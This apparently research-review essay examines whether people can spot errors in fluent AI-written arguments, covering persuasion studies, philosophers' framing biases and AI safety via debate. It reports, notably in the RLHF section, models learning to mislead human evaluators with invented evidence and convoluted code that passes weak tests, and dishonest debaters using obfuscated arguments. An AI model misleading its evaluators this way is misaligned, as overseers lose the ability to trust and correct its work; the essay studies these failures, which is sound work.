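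Fluency can be a reasonable clue that a claim is true. People tend to repeat a true claim more often than any particular false alternative, so familiar claims are more often true. Writers who understand a subject also tend to explain it more clearly. But a language model writes grammatical, well-organised prose whether or not its claims are correct, so clarity is a much weaker sign of understanding in its writing.

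It is uncertain how much this matters for whole arguments, because these experiments used single statements that people knew little about, and legibility had small effects. An argument gives readers much more to go on. Emotional language, another change of wording, made fallacies harder to name but barely more convincing. A direct test would present a sound and a flawed argument, each in a clear and an awkward style, and measure whether readers are worse at telling them apart in the clear style. If fluency simply made both arguments more convincing, it would affect only acceptance bias.

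### Polished moral answers

A polished style might make an answer to a moral question seem wiser as well as more likely to be true. In a 2024 study, Aharoni and colleagues compared university students' and GPT-4's judgments of whether an act was wrong and why. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated ten pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*.

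When participants then guessed which answers came from a computer, they did better than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because those answers seemed better than the students'. Participants evidently detected some difference between the two sets of answers, but not necessarily one in moral reasoning.

A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. The objection is serious because the original comparison varied the author, the wording and the reasons at once. But GPT-4 may also have given better reasons than the undergraduates, who had no particular incentive to write well. Participants' ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they rated the virtue and trustworthiness of an imagined author, and a reader can think highly of an author whose argument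 is weak.

Researchers could separate style from content by having someone rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the students' style. If people preferred whichever version was in GPT-4's style, the reply would be right. If they preferred GPT-4's reasons even in a student's words, Aharoni and colleagues' result would reflect more than polish. Garcia and colleagues' experiment with shortened answers and typing errors came close to this test, but it may have removed reasons along with polish.

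Confident wording may also hide errors. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed an answer much more when its wording expressed certainty, and emphatic words may have helped Claude in Liu and colleagues' quiz. More recent evidence suggests that such words aren't necessary for a model to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive even though they used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for emphatic and hedging language did not reduce their lead.

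### What happens when training rewards approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to produce answers that only look right, without anyone intending it. They trained small open models (about 7 billion parameters), weak even by 2024 standards, and compared how people judged the models' answers before and after RLHF.

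In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write tests for it. The researchers took the correct reading answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and checked the programs with a much larger set of tests.

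The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved their answers more often. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged an answer and how often they approved an incorrect one. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

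| Task and reward | Increase in approval (points) | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after | Incorrect answers approved, before | Incorrect answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

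After training with the first reward, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

The evaluators were at least as careful with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most evaluators made more mistakes with the trained models, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

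The untrained reading model often made obvious mistakes. It invented irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their invented evidence sounded more relevant, and their causal fallacies were subtler. One evaluator cited an argument's invented statistics as the reason for agreeing with it.

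Errors can also hide in text that is hard to read, as they did in the programs. After training, incorrect programs were more tangled and had fewer separate, labelled parts. Evaluators could no longer follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet often failed the evaluator's first test. A clear program would have made the mistake easier to find, so more fluent text does not always hide more errors.

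### How far the result applies to other models

The conditions of the reading task favoured misleading arguments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read one properly in three. The model used for this task, Llama 2, can process only 4,096 tokens at once, so it may often have had to answer without seeing the whole passage. A model that can't find the right answer can earn more reward only by arguing better. But rewarding Llama 2 for correct answers did raise its accuracy, so it must have had some room to improve.

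A different weakness of the programming task is that its reward came from two fixed tests rather than people's judgments, so the training was RLHF only in a loose sense. The researchers checked whether the tests were a good substitute and found that the test results correlated with an evaluator's verdicts almost as strongly as other evaluators' verdicts did (0.59 against 0.63).

Wen and colleagues found that the problem can arise in ordinary training, but they used models that are now several generations old, and their findings don't show how often it happens in current chatbots. Developers of newer models can reward answers that pass thorough tests or match a known solution. This should work better for programming and mathematics than for moral or political advice, where no such check exists.

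Research on political persuasion, which used a much larger sample and stronger models, offers partial support. It concerns training for persuasion rather than approval, but the danger is similar because neither directly rewards accuracy.

### More persuasive and less accurate

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

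The most effective of eight strategies was to give the participant a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6.

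Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to check them. The search-enabled version rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, but those messages all came from one version of GPT-4o, so the figures for other models are less certain.

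The instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The table shows the effects of changing the model, changing its training, or telling it to lie.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
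|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: send whichever of at least 12 drafts a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: train on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: use invented information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second row is closest to Wen and colleagues' experiment because a model that had learned from people's reactions chose what to say. Accuracy fell, as they would predict, but only a little.

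Among open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and across all the experiments, false claims were no more persuasive than the same number of claims in general. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to keep producing facts probably runs out of ones it can state reliably, so its later claims are more often wrong.

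In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded most, models made about 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Participants in the most persuasive conditions therefore read about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones per conversation, compared with an overall average of about one and five.

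### Should many facts persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments give further evidence that the amount of information matters. Their models averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. People also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Because length, speed and the number of claims changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

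People in these experiments seemed almost unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought it had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A precise figure about hospital waiting times looks the same whether it is real or invented, and few people could check 37 such claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

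One could reply that facts and evidence ought to change people's minds, and few people would call it a failure of reasoning if voters responded to evidence about a policy instead of flattery or a moving story. Giving some weight to claims they can't check may also be sensible, since four in five claims in the 2025 study were accurate. On the Bayesian account, these readers are right to change their minds as long as they judge the source's reliability correctly.

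Readers can't easily judge how accurate a model is, though. Someone who had learned from experience to trust GPT-4o would not have known that the newer version's claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points, or that an instruction to use more facts would reduce accuracy further. The newer version was also more persuasive, so readers gave more weight to its less accurate claims.

Even a list of true facts can mislead if the writer has selected them to support one side. Suppose there are 40 relevant facts about a proposed rent cap, 25 against it and 15 in favour. A model told to defend the cap can present 12 true facts for it, and a model told to oppose the cap can present 12 against. A reader who sees only one of these arguments and treats its facts as a fair sample will be equally impressed by either. Argyle (2025) argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*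 that the democratic ideal of people following the better argument works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A model told to persuade presents one position, and the reader can't see what it left out.

The number of claims does not fully explain how persuasive a model is, however. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o made about 12 or 13 relevant, checkable claims per conversation whether or not it was told to be accurate, but it promoted the theories much less effectively when it was. This is likely because there are plenty of true facts on both sides of most political issues, but few that support a false conspiracy theory. A model that has to tell the truth can still fill a conversation about chemtrails with facts, but most of them will do little to support the theory.

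## Does expertise or philosophical training help?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public, and specialists might do better. Expertise can mean knowing the subject, recognising forms of argument, or ignoring irrelevant details of presentation. Suppose a chatbot argues that a drug is safe because safe drugs pass a certain test and this drug passed it. A pharmacologist may know that the drug failed the test, while a logician who knows nothing about the drug may notice that the conclusion doesn't follow, since unsafe drugs might pass too. Someone who ignores irrelevant details of presentation will judge the drug the same way whether the text says that it helped 90% of patients or didn't help 10%.

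Experiments on philosophers have mostly tested how stable their judgments are, and have found them little or no more stable than other people's. Philosophy students do better on tests of reasoning, and part of that advantage probably comes from their studies. Researchers know much less about how well specialists detect mistakes in arguments written by a language model.

### The order of two trolley problems

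Philosophers know the trolley problem well, so it gives them a good chance to show stable judgment. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave two versions of it to philosophers with graduate degrees, other academics and people outside universities. In one version someone flips a switch, and in the other someone pushes a man into the trolley's path. The researchers varied which version came first. The table shows how many people rated the two acts as equally good or bad on a seven-point scale.

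| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

People who saw the pushing case first usually condemned pushing and then rated using the switch about as badly. Those who saw the switch case first were more likely to approve of using the switch and still object to pushing. The order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as other people's, including among the 91 philosophers who had a PhD and specialised or claimed competence in ethics.

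The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. This could explain why pushing the man is wrong but using the switch is not. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, influenced them in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suggests that some philosophers judged the cases first and then chose a principle to fit those judgments.

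A chatbot could exploit this by choosing which example to discuss first, without saying anything false. But the researchers did not find the effect on principles when they looked for it again three years later. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the switch case first, and 62% did after seeing the other case first. The researchers couldn't tell whether the first result was a fluke, because too few people took part under conditions close to the original ones.

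### Specialists and the instruction to reflect

In that later study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman mainly looked for conditions under which order would matter less. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each judged the switch case and one other, in which someone either pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it.

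Participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Among those who saw the pushing case, 24% gave the two acts the same rating when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first, so the order must have changed the verdict of at least about a fifth of them.

Philosophers were not significantly less affected than others, though one analysis found weak evidence of a small advantage (p = 0.08). Order changed the answers of ethics specialists more than those of other philosophers. Among specialists, 26% rated the two acts equally if the switch came first and 56% if it came second. Among other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers made many such comparisons, so it is weak evidence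 that specialists are more affected. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, were no less affected.

Half of the participants were asked to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two acts equally (39% against 54%), so they did think differently about the cases. But the order of the cases affected them no less than it affected the other participants.

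Participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so both options would save 200 on average. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. For this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

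Some of these changes might be reasonable. Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered as much in the second case people read, but it mattered less. Someone might also learn something from one trolley problem that is relevant to the next, though this is less plausible for specialists who already knew both cases.

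### Which effects are weaker in philosophers?

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects. In one case, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants rated a statement about whether he should make the noise. Some saw a version that mentioned only that the swimmers would be saved, and others saw one that mentioned only that the fisherman would be killed.

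In the table, "clear" means the effect was significant by the usual two-sided test. "Weak" means it was significant only by a more lenient test, which assumes that any effect must go in the predicted direction.

| What the researchers varied | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question mentioned saving or killing | Clear | Not detected |
| Whether risky options were framed as gains or losses | Clear | Clear |
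| How people mentally grouped costs and benefits | Weak | Weak |
| Whether there was an irrelevant extra option | Weak | Weak |
| Whether the person judging was also the one acting | Not detected | Not detected |

Overall, the wording affected both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. However, the researchers' preprint, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020), concluded that philosophers were less biased in the shark case and in the choice between risky options. In a later discussion, Wiegmann acknowledged that only the advantage in the risky choice would remain significant after a correction for testing five effects.

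This doesn't fit well with the 2015 study, in which the description of the risky options affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. The difference might come from chance, the wording or the comparison groups, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other highly educated people. The results so far suggest philosophers may resist some simple changes of wording, such as "killed" instead of "saved", but remain susceptible to the order of trolley problems and the framing of risks. The last effect in the table may not exist. Two studies in 2013 had reported it in both philosophers and laypeople, but in opposite directions.

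### Does studying philosophy make people better at reasoning?

Philosophy courses teach students to take arguments apart more than to keep a steady opinion about trolley problems, and there is some evidence that philosophers are good at analysing arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite work from 1991 in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

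In a 1986 study, undergraduates did no better on the Wason selection task after 40 hours of lectures on formal logic. In a common version of the task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Someone can therefore know the rules of logic and still not apply them to an unfamiliar problem.

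Comparing philosophers with other people can't show that studying philosophy improves reasoning, because good reasoners may be more likely to study it. In their 2024 review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez found no good evidence either way. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a version of the cognitive reflection test.

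Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students with better verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, were more likely to choose philosophy, so the researchers adjusted for SAT scores when comparing students' results near the end of college. Family income, schooling and natural ability will mostly have influenced the SAT scores too, so this adjustment removes much of their effect without separate measurements.

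Philosophy majors still did better than other students on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, averaging 573 after the adjustment compared with 540. They also did better on the LSAT, a law school admissions test that mainly assesses logical reasoning, averaging 157 compared with 155. Philosophy ranked first on both among the 57 majors with enough students to compare. It ranked 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE, which suggests that philosophy majors weren't simply better at every test.

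Philosophy majors' advantage on the LSAT was useful but modest, at 0.35 standard deviations. A philosophy major would outscore another student with the same SAT scores roughly 60% of the time.

Only some students take these tests, so the results would be misleading if weaker philosophy majors avoided them more than weaker students in other subjects did. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this. They also got similar results when they instead gave more weight to students who resembled those in the other group in background, test scores and political views.

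But the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so students who were already unusually good at logic may have looked no better than others at the start. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge this and suggest giving students the same test at the beginning and end of college. Motivation could also matter, since philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and those who had long planned to become lawyers may have prepared harder for it.

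Philosophy majors also described themselves as somewhat more curious, rigorous and open-minded than other students did, even after the researchers adjusted for how students had described themselves in their first year. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because students may learn from philosophy that good thinkers question their own opinions and so be more inclined to say they do.

### Why stable judgment is not enough to find a false premise

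People with training in argument give different verdicts on the same moral case when someone rewords it. The experiments on order and framing asked participants to accept the facts as given and say what was right, not to evaluate arguments, so there were no false premises or invalid steps to find.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a treatment because it saves 200 of every 800 patients, when it actually saves 50. A reader who is unaffected by framing but doesn't know the real figure would accept the argument. The same reader would also accept it if the chatbot said that 600 of the 800 die, which is the same false claim in different words. A specialist who remembers the trial would reject both versions, even if framing affects her choice between two treatments whose results she accepts.

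Training in logic won't help readers spot the false figure either. It should help more when the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow, as when someone infers that a treatment works because most patients recovered, without asking how many would have recovered anyway. The LSAT results suggest that philosophy students would be somewhat better than others at noticing this kind of error. Nobody has shown that they would notice it as often in a fluent answer from a chatbot they trust.

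### Philosophers reading answers from language models

In an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. Readers saw his answer to each question alongside four of the model's and tried to pick his. Experts on his work were right about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. But the task was to recognise an author rather than judge an argument, and a scholar could correctly identify a bad argument as Dennett's because it appears in one of his books.

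Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, asked philosophers to judge the quality of answers instead. They recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students in 2023, a few of whom later dropped out. Each year, the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered all the questions. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

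| Year | Model | Average for the model | Average for the professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025, the model was ahead on all six qualities that participants rated. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). For the rigour of its arguments, it scored 4.4 against 3.9. In interviews, the same group insisted that AI lacked originality and real philosophical depth. One participant, who had challenged the model's argument about free will, complained that it only repeated its original points or added an irrelevant theory.

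The interviews and the ratings may both be accurate. A short written answer can be clear and well organised even if its author would defend it badly in discussion. Participants may also have undervalued AI when they knew they were talking about it, or overvalued its polish when they didn't know who wrote the answer.

The ratings don't show whether the model's arguments were sound. An answer with a subtle mistake could score well for rigour if nobody noticed the mistake, and the researchers included no answers with known flaws. The professors may also not have done their best work, since they were paid only 40 yuan a year. Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as unfinished and report no significance tests for these scores. With so few raters and only 11 human answers a year, modest differences could easily be due to chance.

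### A competition for AI-written philosophy

The AI Philosophy Competition will have more prominent judges assess essays by stronger models. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising the competition with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI must have written most of each essay, though humans may give some guidance, and entrants must explain how they produced it. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and a further $5,000 is available for creative methods.

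The result could show how highly leading philosophers rate the best AI-written philosophy. It will be weaker evidence about a chatbot's typical answer, because entrants can generate hundreds of essays and submit the best. The judges will also know that every entry is mainly the work of an AI, and they won't have human essays for comparison. If a judge admires an essay, that is some evidence that its argument is good, but the judge may have missed a flaw.

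The competition would be more informative about readers if several judges assessed each essay separately and the organisers published the judges' reasons. If one judge found a fatal mistake in an essay that another had praised for its rigour, at least one would be wrong. Researchers could also add an invalid step to a winning essay and measure how many other philosophers notice.

### Experts looking for mistakes

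Peer reviewers of scientific papers know their subject and have experience judging arguments, and medical researchers have tested them by planting errors in papers. In an experiment reported by Schroter and colleagues in 2008, about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received papers with nine major methodological errors added to each. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and short training courses made little difference. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Still, even people with relevant expertise who are looking for problems can miss many of them.

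People wrote those papers, and there are few similar figures for AI-written reasoning. The closest result comes from Wen and colleagues' programming task, in which students with Python experience misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs.

Mathematicians and scientists often grade AI answers, but usually to find out how good the model is. These studies treat the experts' verdicts as the ground truth, so they can't measure how often the experts are wrong. In mathematics, a computer can check formal proofs instead. Researchers could give mathematicians ordinary written versions of proofs that had passed or failed such a check, provided that the written and formal versions contained the same steps. This would measure how many bad proofs the mathematicians accept and how many good ones they reject.

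## Does hearing the opposing argument help?

A second model arguing for the opposite answer could point out mistakes that readers of a chatbot's answer would otherwise have to find themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge and rewarding each copy only if the judge picks its side. In most experiments, people who judged a debate chose the right answer more often than people who heard a single adviser, but that adviser was wrong half the time. It is much less clear that debate helps more than an adviser who is usually right.

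### Why a lie should be easier to attack than to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The defender of a false answer has to hide every weak point, because the opponent only needs to find one. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers a range contains. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25, because she has wrongly counted 91. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all 100. Alice must therefore say how many primes each half of the range contains, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob, her opponent, disputes the 11. She splits that half again, giving 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the 5. Since her figures have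 to add up, the extra prime must always be in one half or the other. After seven splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice had said 25, Bob could not have won, because she could have answered every challenge correctly. The method also works for very large problems, since 40 splits would be enough for numbers up to a trillion.

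Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In this theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations can use one adviser to settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and probably much harder problems too. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real debaters aren't perfect.

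The method also requires the opponent to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that, in debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could identify the faulty step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that an opponent facing such an "obfuscated argument" can do no better than guess.

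### Debates about a hidden story

Most of the early experiments with human judges used hard reading questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters knew the story. This imitates a future where AI systems know more than the people supervising them.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each possible answer to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters, and to pick supporting quotes. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story, and three of them answered each question in each condition. Quotes made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard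 Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal of each argument. The 16 best judges from a trial group of 32 had five minutes per judgment, but they still did no better than with quotes alone.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success, in an experiment where judges could not read the story at all. They saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations from the story, which software guaranteed were genuine. Judges could question both debaters and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer.

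Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then obtained a similar result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. Trained judges made 953 judgments across the conditions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 are both now several generations old.

| Who argued | Judges' access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
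|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, no rebuttal | 90 seconds | 72–74% with quotes only | 68–72% |
| Writers, one rebuttal | 5 minutes | 75% with quotes only | 72% |
| Student debaters and researchers | None | 74% with one adviser (96 judgments) | 84% (154 judgments) |
| GPT-4 | None | 80% with one adviser (76 judgments) | 78% (87 judgments) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 60% with no help, 78% with one adviser | 88% |

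The ranges in the first row depend on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. In the second row, judges could decline to answer, and declining counts as incorrect. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was statistically significant both for human debaters and for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Why the early and later results differ

In the first two experiments, judges without arguments still had the quotes, which made the comparison more demanding. Khan and colleagues' 60% is the accuracy of people who had neither quotes nor arguments, so part of the 28-point gain must come from seeing the quotes. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it was more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and less accurate with arguments alone. They expect their results to hold only where debaters can supply evidence that the judge can verify. Otherwise, a debater with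 the wrong answer could invent a different story that the judge couldn't check.

But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, even though human advisers in consultancies revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%). In about half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest adviser, whereas an opponent in a debate would have good reason to quote it.

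The length of the exchange may matter too. If a debate always ends after one rebuttal, nobody can answer a lie told in that rebuttal. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters never knew which round would be the last, so any lie might be exposed. A quarter of the judges' mistakes in these debates came when the judges ended the debate after one round. Letting judges ask questions seems less important, since Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask any.

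Debaters also differed in skill. GPT-4 often repeated quotes and rarely addressed its opponent's points. As a lone adviser, it argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right 87% of the time when it defended one, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when lone advisers were. If the same is true of human judges, debate should become more valuable as models get better at arguing.

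Finally, the judges in the first experiment were online workers who typically spent less than a minute on each question. Khan and colleagues' judges had practised for five weeks, and Michael and colleagues' judges received a score after every debate. Effort is unlikely to explain everything, because the selected judges in the two-turn experiment had five minutes and still gained nothing. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

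### Claims people already have opinions about

Judges often already have an opinion about a real controversy, whereas they had none about the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued either one side or both, citing sources the researchers had given it.

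Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and went from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. With consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 5 points for sceptics, even though sceptics gained as much from hearing both sides.

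The largest recent experiment used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people across ten unfamiliar scientific topics. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

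Among people who read a debate and answered alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, a significant increase. In the consultancy group, it barely changed, from 51% to 49%. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of its gain only brought it up to that level. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

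Two other groups also read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54% before they went on to discuss it. Neither increase was significant alone, but accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 59%. This is reasonable evidence that debate can help without a hidden text, though judges still got about two in five questions wrong. Recchia and colleagues had people read a model's arguments for both answers and then question the model, and found no significant overall improvement in accuracy.

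### How misleading was the single adviser?

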